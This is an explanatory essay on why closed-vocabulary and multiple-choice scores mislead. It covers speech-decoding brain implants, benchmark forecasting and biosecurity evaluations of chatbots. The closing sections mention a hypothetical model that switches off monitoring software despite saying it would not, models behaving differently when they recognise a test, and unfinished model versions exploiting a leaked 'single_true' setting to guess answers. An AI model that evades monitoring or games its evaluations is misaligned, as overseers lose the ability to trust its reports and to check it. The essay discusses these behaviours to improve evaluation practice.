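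The Next Web's *Scientists use AI system to translate brain activity into text* (2020) reported that for one participant "just 3% of sentences needed to be corrected", but the figure was for words. If word errors were independent, about 24% of nine-word sentences would contain at least one. If the decoder's errors mostly came from replacing whole sentences with others from its closed list, the share of sentences with errors would be closer to 3%. The article's figure could therefore have been roughly right for sentences, but only because the list was closed.

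Some outlets made the restriction easy to see. Winter, in *Artificial Intelligence Decodes Speech from Brain Activity*, put the limit of 30 to 50 sentences in the subheading, though the article wrongly described the participants as listening. The Guardian's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Develop AI That Can Turn Brain Activity Into Text*, mentioned "50 set sentences" near the start and gave examples. Makin's laboratory described the coverage as "generally quite positive", despite "occasional hyperbole", in Purdue University's *Press for Makin et al., "Machine Translation of Cortical Activity to Text"* (2020).

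There is little evidence that the 3% figure created expectations about brain implants. Facebook, which helped fund the research, had already announced in 2017, three years before the paper, that it wanted people to type from brain activity at 100 words a minute.

### Forecasts that depend on a score

Modern forecasters often use closed tests deliberately, because a forecasting question needs an answer that everyone will accept when the deadline arrives. "What will the best score on this benchmark be on 30 June 2025?" has such an answer, but people would argue about the answer to "Will AI understand mathematics by 2025?" Because closed tests are easy to grade, forecasts cover them more often than open-ended work.

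Careful writers of forecasting questions try to compensate by adding other requirements, so that a high multiple-choice score can't settle the question alone. A long-running question about artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a forecasting website, requires a single system to average 90% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and to reach at least 75% in every subject. The system must also pass a two-hour conversation test, assemble a model car from instructions and write programs.

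A related Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI has easier requirements, including a test in which a system decides which of two things a pronoun refers to. In spring 2022, the median forecast moved about a decade earlier within a few months. Several impressive models with high benchmark scores had just appeared, so the scores probably contributed. But these models also explained jokes, drew pictures and controlled robots. Metaculus doesn't record why each person changed a forecast, so the evidence that closed-vocabulary scores caused the change is circumstantial.

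Trend lines have another weakness, because accuracy can't rise above 100%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. A straight line through those two points would pass 100% in early 2024. Scores instead levelled off a little above 90%. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked the exam in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contained errors.

Scores on a benchmark can stay flat near the ceiling or near chance even while AI is improving. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, introduced an index that combines many benchmarks of different difficulty on a single scale, so that progress remains visible after systems max out the easier ones. This deals with the ceiling, but if most of the benchmarks have short answers that a program can check, the index will still mainly measure that kind of work.

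### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

AI developers can predict some results of training a larger model quite accurately, including its average loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the words that actually come next in a text. Predicting its score on a particular exam is harder. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice scoring.

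They studied a common method in which the model doesn't write an answer. Instead, a program reads off the probability that the model gives to each option and counts the question as correct if the right option has the highest. Suppose three models of increasing size have to complete "The capital of Australia is", with Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth as the options:

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne and Perth combined | Canberra's share of the four | Result |
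|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 8% | 2% | 50% | Right |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 5% | 43% | Wrong |
| Large | 60% | 20% | 5% | 71% | Right |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because each model also gives some probability to words outside the list.)

The probability of the right answer, Canberra, rises steadily with model size, but the scored result goes from right to wrong and back to right. The medium model has learned that the sentence calls for a large Australian city, which raises the probability of Sydney even more than that of Canberra. To predict the score, a forecaster would also need to know how the probability of each wrong option changes.

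The score is calculated in steps. The first converts the logarithm of the right answer's probability into the probability itself, the second divides that by the total probability of all the options, and the third reduces the result to right or wrong. Using five families of models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each quantity tracked the amount of computation used in training. The relationship weakened over these steps because the later quantities depend on the specific wrong options.

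This explanation applies most directly to tests scored from probabilities. A chatbot that reasons before picking a letter works differently, though the wrong options still affect its score. Other kinds of scoring can also distort a trend. If a model has to get ten digits right and has a 70% chance on each, it gets the full number right only 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, this rises to 35%, and at 99%, to 90%. In an earlier paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many seemingly sudden jumps in ability came from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring.

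Prediction is still possible despite both results. David Owen of Epoch AI tested forecasts for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, across a tenfold increase in computation. The average error was 18 percentage points for individual tasks but only six for the average score on a set of difficult ones. Meta predicted Llama 3's score on a multiple-choice science exam by first estimating the probability of the right answer and then converting that to accuracy. Its forecast extrapolated over a 10,000-fold increase in computation and was only slightly too low. But even a correct forecast of an exam score doesn't show what the model can do without the answer options.

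### MMLU and MATH

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MMLU and on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Both forecasts for the first deadline were too low.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |

The forecasters hadn't expected the best MATH score to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly optimistic, since the best system at the time scored 6.9%.

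Other forecasters made the same mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the MATH result that later occurred and a 7.2% chance to the MMLU result. AI experts did better, at 21.4% and 25%, but they also expected slower progress than occurred.

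Someone could underestimate these scores and still overestimate what they would mean. The 50.3% on MATH came from Google's Minerva, which wrote many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common final answer. With one attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%. Such voting works well when every problem has a single short answer but is much less useful for a proof or a research plan, where two good attempts may have nothing in common. Minerva's developers also checked its reasoning and found that correct answers usually came from sound solutions, so the score did reflect real mathematical ability on this kind of problem.

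The MATH paper had reported that a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%. Inferring that a system scoring 50% could do that student's work would have been natural but could have been badly wrong, as software tests from the following year show. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 78.5% on MMLU, which would have seemed remarkable in 2021. Yet it solved only 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark introduced in October 2023 that tests whether systems can fix real problems in software projects, and that was the best result of any model at the time.

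Forecasters in the tournaments predicted only scores, so the results can't show how many would have made this second mistake about what those scores would imply. The results do show that correcting for an inflated test doesn't justify expecting slow progress. The gap on SWE-bench soon shrank, and by late 2025 the best systems could solve about 80% of a checked subset of its problems.

### The case against underclaiming

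Samuel Bowman, a language researcher who helped create the GLUE benchmark, warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that researchers trying to correct hype were making false claims themselves. In one of his examples, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added a distracting sentence to each SQuAD paragraph in 2017, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Researchers kept citing this result as a weakness of current technology, although newer systems performed much better with the distractions.

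Bowman argued that understating what AI can do damages researchers' credibility. People who hear that AI can't do something and then see it done may also doubt warnings about biased hiring software. Underclaiming also leaves people less prepared for much more capable systems. This is a strong argument against treating an old failure as a permanent limit, but researchers can accept it and still point out that a particular score came from a closed test.

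The doubts about SQuAD were soon outdated. In 2018 one of its creators observed that even elementary school reading tests were harder. At the time, the best systems scored below 60% on RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese school pupils, but by autumn 2019 the best score was about 89%. RACE is multiple choice, which limits what the score shows, but its questions often require inference, which SQuAD's critics had rightly said was missing.

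In June 2018 SQuAD's creators released a harder version that included questions with no answer in the accompanying paragraph, and by March 2019 a system had passed the human score on it. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* quotes Tal Linzen, a linguist who worked on the HANS test, wondering whether such models were just "picking up weird tricks that happen to work". The suspicion was reasonable for the models of 2019, and HANS had provided evidence for it. But it would have been a poor basis for predicting the next five years, because later models could answer questions about documents in their own words.

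Brain implants followed a similar course, going from decoding 50 fixed sentences to a 125,000-word vocabulary within four years. A reader who believed the "mind-reading" headlines would have misunderstood the 2020 decoder, but might have forecast later progress better than one who dismissed the whole approach because the decoder was limited to a list of sentences.

The longest overcorrection came after ALPAC. The committee correctly wrote that rapid success was very unlikely, but it also recommended continuing the scientific research. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless, and that an interest in it was "almost shameful" for years afterwards.

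## Speech implants from 50 to 125,000 words

Speech implants handled only a few dozen words in 2021, but within about two years that was no longer a good reason to dismiss them. *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria* (Moses, Metzger and colleagues, July 2021) described a man who had lost his speech to a stroke at age 20. Surgeons had placed a sheet of 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain, over the area that controls speech. When he tried to say sentences made from a list of 50 words, the system had a median word error rate (WER) of 25.6%.

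Twenty-five months later, in August 2023, two teams reported implants that decoded new sentences from much larger vocabularies. Willett and colleagues used a vocabulary of 125,000 words. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2023) used one of 1,024. In 2024, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reported 99.6% accuracy on 50 words for another participant, and then 97.5% on 125,000 words. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, that system stayed at 97.5% for more than eight months.

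All the scores below come from prompted sentences, which the participant reads from a screen and then tries to say or spell.

| Study | Participant | Electrodes | Vocabulary | WER | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses and colleagues, 2021 | Man, stroke | 128, on the surface | 50 | 25.6% | 15 |
| *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, 2022 | Same man | Same implant | 1,152, spelled out | 10.5% | 7 |
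| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Woman, ALS | 128, inside the cortex | 50 / 125,000 | 9.1% / 23.8% | 62 |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Woman, stroke | 253, on the surface | 1,024 | 25.5% | 78 |
| *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, 2024 | Man, ALS | 256, inside the cortex | 50 / 125,000 | 0.4% / 2.5% | About 30 |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | Same man as in 2024 | Same implant | 125,000 | Under 1% aloud, 3.5% silently | 31 aloud, 50 silently |

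The restricted scores poorly predicted how much accuracy each system would lose. Moving from 50 words to 125,000 multiplied the error rate by 2.6 for Willett's participant and by about six for the man with ALS, whose rate was still much lower. Metzger and colleagues also tested a fixed list of 50 phrases offline and got a WER of 4.9%, about half of Willett's 50-word figure. On new sentences, their system did slightly worse than Willett's, even though its vocabulary was less than a hundredth of the size.

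### Sounds instead of words

The 2021 decoder treated every word as a separate label. To train it, the man attempted single words 9,800 times over 22 hours of recording, or nearly 200 attempts per word. At that rate, 125,000 words would take 55,000 hours, more than six years of continuous recording.

Spelling words out with a code word for each letter avoids this problem, but each letter took 2.5 seconds, so the same man managed only about seven words a minute.

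The 2023 systems decoded phonemes, the 39 or so sounds that distinguish English words. All the sounds in "ambulance" also occur in other common words, so a decoder can learn them without the participant ever attempting "ambulance". Researchers can add the word without new brain recordings by putting its pronunciation in a dictionary and including the word in the language model.

In the system that Card and colleagues used, decoding works as follows:

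1. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates from the brain activity how likely each phoneme is. It can also choose silence or a "blank", which means no new sound.
2. A search program looks for sequences of dictionary words whose pronunciations fit these estimates, giving preference to words that often follow one another in English.
3. When the sentence ends, the program keeps the 100 best candidates, and a large language model helps choose between them.

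The large language model therefore picks from a list of sentences that fit the brain signals reasonably well. It can still pick the wrong one, but it can't produce a sentence that isn't on the list.

Training the network was difficult because the participants couldn't speak intelligibly, so nobody knew exactly when they were attempting each sound. The researchers used connectionist temporal classification, a method from speech recognition that needs only the order of the phonemes in the prompted sentence. It adds up the probabilities of all the timings that would produce that order, and training raises the total.

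### How much each change helped

In Willett and colleagues' tests, the neural network got 21.4% of phonemes wrong with the 50-word vocabulary and 19.7% with the 125,000-word one. Although its decoding was slightly worse with 50 words, the word error rate was much lower because the restricted vocabulary let the language model correct more of the mistakes.

They then decoded the 50-word recordings again with increasingly large vocabularies. Most of the small vocabulary's advantage disappeared once the vocabulary exceeded about 100 words, and the error rate levelled off at around 1,000. Similarly, when Metzger and colleagues simulated expanding their vocabulary from 1,024 words to 39,378, the WER rose only from 25.5% to 27.6%. In both analyses, though, the participant's sentences contained only words from the original small set. The decoder could mistake those words for the added ones, but it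 never had to decode an added word correctly, so these results don't show how well it would handle rare words.

Several studies also measured the effect of changing one part of a system while using the same participant's recordings:

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a language model, 50 words (Moses and colleagues) | Words wrong | 60.5% | 25.6% |
| Adding a dictionary and language model to letter decoding (*Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*) | Letters wrong | 35.1% | 6.1% |
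| Adding a dictionary and language model, 1,024 words (Metzger and colleagues) | Phonemes wrong | 29.4% | 18.5% |
| Improving the language model, 125,000 words (Willett and colleagues) | Words wrong | 23.8% | 17.4% |
| Also testing on sentences recorded closer in time to the training sentences (same study) | Words wrong | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Adding a second set of 64 electrodes (same study) | Words wrong | 32% | 21% |

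Willett and colleagues estimated that each doubling of the number of electrodes multiplies the WER by 0.57. The next participant had 256 electrodes in the speech area instead of 128, so this trend alone would have reduced the WER from 23.8% to about 14%. The improved language model would have lowered it further, to about 10%, but the actual WER was 2.5%. The two participants differed in their disease, their brains and the exact placement of their electrodes, so nobody can say how much of the remaining improvement came from better methods.

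More data helped too. Without any training sentences from the day of the test, the WER for Willett's participant was 30%. Card and colleagues could also train on sentences from the man's daily life that he had confirmed as correct, and more than 97,000 came out right at the first attempt. In 2026 they reported that switching to a transformer, a different type of neural network, had brought his error rate when copying aloud below 1%. But they didn't formally compare it with the old network, and by then they also had more data.

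### Nearly two years at home

At home, the man communicated at an average of 56 words a minute with the implant. Before that, he had managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people who had learned to understand his speech. He made the implant his main way of communicating and used it to work full time.

He rated 92.3% of sentences at home as at least mostly correct. Like the share of completely correct sentences, this figure can't be subtracted from the 99% word accuracy for copying aloud, because it counts sentences instead of words. It also depends on his threshold for "mostly correct", which he told the researchers was at least two thirds of the words in a sentence. A device that got every third word wrong would have a word accuracy of 67%, yet all its longer sentences could pass.

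The 92.3% also includes sentences that the user corrected. It is the sum of the 53.3% of sentences that came out right, the 26.1% that were mostly correct and the 12.9% that he corrected on the screen by looking at buttons or moving a cursor. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports the corrected sentences separately, which leaves 79% correct or mostly correct. The 79% may be too low, because he changed only 12.7% of the words in the sentences he corrected, so many of them would have counted as mostly correct anyway. The comparable figure before corrections must lie between 79% and 92%.

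His ratings allow a rough estimate of the word error rate at home. He thought that most of his longer "mostly correct" sentences had 85% to 95% of their words right. If 10% of the words in all "mostly correct" sentences were wrong, between a third and all of the words in "incorrect" sentences were wrong, and sentences in all groups were the same length, then about 7% to 12% of his words came out wrong. The natural comparison is the 3.5% error rate for silent copying, because he came to prefer silent speech at home. The true home rate may be lower, because he said that very short sentences, which contain few words, caused most of the complete failures.

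Free speech is harder to decode than copied sentences. In a copying test, the system receives a cue that the participant is about to speak, whereas at home it had to detect this itself. When he dozed off, it sometimes detected speech and wrote nonsense. Accuracy also varied with his tiredness, his speaking speed and the topic.

Press coverage again favoured the higher number. The Next Web's headline, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, applied the copying score to the patient's everyday speech. The vocabulary was open this time, but the researchers had chosen the sentences. Nature Asia's press release *Brain implant restores communication independence at home* (2026) gave both figures and noted that consistently high accuracy in natural conversation was still a goal.

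### What the reviewers asked

The journal published the referees' comments and the researchers' replies as a *Peer Review File*. All three referees were enthusiastic, but each asked about the home ratings. One wanted to see examples of "mostly correct" sentences. Another asked how many words he had to correct, and whether a plural in place of a singular counted as an error. (It did. He was supposed to mark a sentence as correct only if it matched exactly what he had tried to say.)

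Readers need examples such as "He was also creating a video game for killer whales," which counted as mostly correct. The sentence is grammatical, so a listener couldn't tell that any of its words were wrong. This is a side effect of using a language model.

The third referee asked whether the researchers had tried to measure how accurate the participant's ratings were. They replied that they had no objective way to do this. They had told the participant that the system learned from the sentences he marked as correct, so careless ratings would make it worse. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button for less than 1% of sentences.

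That incentive is a good reason to trust him, but the researchers could have checked a random sample of his sentences with him. They argued that they couldn't reasonably ask him what he had meant by every faulty sentence, but a sample would have been enough. At his old typing speed, he could have typed out 100 sentences in less than three hours, and he would have had to type only the faulty ones.

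### Inner speech and other implants

Attempting to speak is tiring, so some people would rather not move their mouths at all. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, from 2025, tested three participants who imagined saying sentences shown on a screen. With 50 words, their error rates were 24%, 14% and 33%. The first two were Willett's participant and the man in the home study. When they attempted to speak, their error rates with 50 words had been 9.1% and 0.4%. With 125,000 words, the two participants tested had error rates ranging from 26% to 54%. Inner speech therefore works with an open vocabulary, but at best about as well as attempted speech did in 2023. The researchers also trained these decoders on recordings of attempted speech, which might be harder to obtain from someone who can't move at all.

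An implant doesn't guarantee high accuracy, even with a small vocabulary. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* (2024), two people with electrodes in a different part of the brain imagined saying eight words, two of them made up. The decoder picked the right word 79% of the time for one person and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of the results in this section come from one person each, so nobody knows how often a new patient would do as well as the man in the home study.

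Other teams have extended the approach to Mandarin and to gestures. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* decoded 394 Mandarin syllables, each with its tone, and got 61.5% of the characters in prompted sentences right from the brain signals alone. A language model raised this to 73.1%, though the test was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 62% to 81%. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* (2026) used surface implants to let people control an avatar by attempting speech and gestures at the same time.

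A speech implant can also be designed for a closed vocabulary. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (2023), a participant with ALS operated computer applications with six spoken commands. Median accuracy was 90.6% over three months without recalibration.

### What a forecaster could have seen in 2021

Vocabulary size would have been a misleading guide to which technology had better prospects. The 2021 implant could output only 50 words. The first well-known EEG-to-text system, published in 2022, could output any English word, but later tests found that it did just as well on random noise.

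The 2021 paper contained better evidence than its vocabulary size. Before the language model played any part, the decoder picked the right word out of 50 in 47.1% of attempts, compared with 2% for guessing. When decoding sentences, the system got 60.5% of words wrong without the language model, while random sentences written by the language model were 92.1% wrong. The brain recordings were clearly supplying information about the words. (This control was weaker than feeding noise through the whole system. The spelling study did something closer to that a year later, replacing the decoder's letter probabilities with random ones, and its accuracy collapsed.)

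The word decoder had also trained on attempts at single words, so unlike the 2020 decoder with its fixed list of sentences, it couldn't have memorised recordings of the test sentences. The signals remained usable over 81 weeks without daily or weekly recalibration of the system. Adding recordings more than a year old to the training data improved accuracy in the final weeks, so a forecaster could expect more data to help.

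A larger vocabulary also seemed plausible. The electrodes most useful for telling words apart lay over an area that earlier research had linked to movements of the vocal tract. People make every English word from the same small set of movements, so a decoder that could detect them would not need to learn each word separately. A handwriting implant had already succeeded with small units that same year, turning a paralysed man's attempts to write letters into text at 18 words a minute.

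The forecaster couldn't have learned from any of this how soon implants would handle an open vocabulary. The evidence for decoding whole sentences came from one man who couldn't speak, and his implant decoded a quarter of his words incorrectly even when it had only 50 to choose from. Willett and colleagues didn't publish their estimate of the benefit of extra electrodes until 2023. A forecaster in 2021 could reasonably have expected implants to reach large vocabularies eventually, while giving low odds to 97.5% accuracy within three years.

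## Multiple-choice tests in safety evaluation

Safety evaluators rely heavily on written tests of related knowledge to judge whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Many of these tests are multiple-choice, which makes them quick to grade. Evaluators can't ask amateurs to try making a weapon, and even a study with harmless materials takes months and a fully equipped laboratory. Developers may replace the chatbot before anyone has analysed the results.

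### WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test

One widely used test is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *ICCU* (2026) reports that it has 1,273 four-option questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains that publishing questions about dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the test covers precursors, neighbours or components of that knowledge instead. The paper says that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. It doesn't say that a model with a high score is unsafe, since knowing separate facts is different from combining them into a working plan.

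The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to practical work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version with 322 questions written by virologists. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. To get any credit, a model has to select every true statement and no false ones. A group of 36 human experts averaged 22.1%. When Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and GPT-6 Astra now scores 55.8%.

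Lucky guesses add little to these scores. A question with four statements has 16 possible selections and one with ten has 1,024, so random guessing would succeed at most about 6% of the time. But all-or-nothing scoring widens the differences between test-takers. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, the experts' score of 22.1% would mean they judged 78% of statements correctly, and Astra's 55.8% would mean 91%. Astra's score is two and a half times the experts', but its advantage on a single statement would be only 13 percentage points.

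Even a perfect score on VCT would be weak evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's results on the questions without images, states that VCT measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

### What the options reveal

WMDP's format gives models more help than VCT's. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the answer options for WMDP's biology questions without the questions. The models chose correctly 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%.

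All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, they would have all been right on only about 179 questions, so they were mostly using the same clues or the same background knowledge. At least one of them is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended before WMDP's release.

O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions, leaving 868. On the remaining questions, the three models' options-only accuracy works out at between 27% and 34%. The researchers also made a version in which the model never sees the options together. A program picks the answer that the model finds most probable, adjusting for length, so chance is still 25%. (This version has 1,076 questions, because some make sense only with their options.)

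| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 | Options scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| The researchers' own model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Same design, biology text filtered out | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

The guessable questions may also be easier for someone who knows biology, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop between the second and third columns. The scores in the last column may be too low, because a model that can state a fact may still assign a low probability to the exam's wording of it.

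The bottom two rows matter most for safety. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing certain documents from a model's training data could keep it ignorant of dangerous biology. The filtered model kept 54% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the full test, and 53% on the 868 harder questions. When the program scored each option separately, the filtered model kept none of that advantage. Someone who looked only at the ordinary multiple-choice score would conclude that the safeguard had half failed, but it may have worked much better.

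A low score can be misleading too. The filtered models did well on another set of biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that cannot answer WMDP questions from memory might therefore still be able to use dangerous material it finds with a search tool, although its user could find that material without the model.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

An uplift study avoids some of these problems by measuring how much AI help improves people's performance on a real task. Most early uplift studies tested planning on paper. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Plans written with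 Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group's. The institute found no comparable trial at six other developers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in the laboratory rather than on paper. The 153 participants came from the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates, and had no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. After they had four hours of training in using chatbots, an independent statistician's program randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

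Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone, with safety training but no protocols or technical instruction, and had to choose which supplies to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three form the core of a method for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

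The table counts everyone assigned to a group, including people who dropped out.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
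| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, those with AI did significantly better at cell culture (79.7% versus 62.5%), but the researchers tested only for a benefit and didn't correct for having several outcomes, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The group with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average and tended to get further through the other tasks.

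### What the trial can exclude

The researchers had planned for a success rate of 18.8% on the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. The result rules out an improvement that large, since the top of the interval is 6.9 points, but it doesn't rule out a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

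Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. AI most likely provides a modest benefit, and a large one is unlikely for these novices with these models.

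This seems inconsistent with o3, one of the models in the trial, scoring twice as high as virologists on VCT. But virologists write VCT's questions and know which details matter. A novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more didn't do significantly better at cell culture, though participants chose how much to use them.

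Hong and colleagues also made the trial easier than real misuse by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, which made it harder. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial didn't include the stronger models released after August 2025, and participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only that month. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a later trial in which people prepared virology protocols. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, versus 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Anthropic calls this a "protocol uplift trial", so it tested planning, and its results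 don't establish whether success in the laboratory would rise as much.

### Asking a model about its values

Evaluators also use closed tests to study whether a model is honest or what it would do with more power. The options in these tests can give away answers too, as TruthfulQA's did. Even with better options, a model's answers may not match its behavior. A model asked "Would you switch off monitoring software to finish a job faster?" can choose "no" over "yes" and still switch the software off when it gets in the way of a real job, where the desirable choice may be less obvious than it is in the question.

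Forcing a model to choose can create an opinion. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues studied the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four levels of agreement, with no neutral option. Models gave different answers when they didn't have to pick one, and when the researchers changed the wording that forced a choice. In 2025 Ariba Khan and colleagues found similar instability in surveys of models' cultural preferences. If a model is indifferent between two outcomes but has to choose one, the order of the options may decide its answer.

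In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Pengrui Han and colleagues gave models personality questionnaires and then tasks that measured behaviour such as risk-taking and flattery. The questionnaire answers didn't reliably predict the behaviour. Telling a model to adopt a certain personality changed its answers as intended but had little consistent effect on its behaviour.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), by Hua Shen and colleagues, covered 56 values in 12 countries and 11 areas of life. The researchers asked models how much they agreed with each value, then had them choose between an action that fitted it and one that didn't. The models' choices often didn't match their stated values. The actions were also options on a list, so the study compares two closed tests and doesn't measure what models do when they aren't given options.

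These results are good reasons not to treat reassuring questionnaire answers as evidence of safe behaviour, though an alarming answer would still be worth investigating. Observing how a model behaves on tasks gives better evidence, but the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI lists test awareness as a limitation of its own alignment tests, which examine behaviour.

### Thresholds that new models already pass

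AI developers use the biology tests to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" capability if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The higher "Critical" level covers helping experts develop new ones. OpenAI uses four tests for the High level, each with a threshold based on human experts' scores. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results.

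| Test | Format | Threshold | Score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Tacit knowledge | Four options | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA | Short answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the four thresholds once refusals count as correct. The test it fails, ProtocolQA, was originally multiple-choice, and OpenAI removed the options to make it harder and more realistic. But Astra passes TroubleshootingBench, which also has no options and uses unpublished procedures, so the answer format can't explain all of its high scores.

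OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the ceiling to distinguish models. It is considering retiring both. It nevertheless concludes that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High, but says laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion.

A test can leak information about its answer set even if it has no written options. In one test that OpenAI is retiring, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The number that would bind, which was always one, was supposed to be hidden from the model. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred it from a setting whose name included "single_true". This information would raise the chance of a correct random guess from about 3% to 20%.

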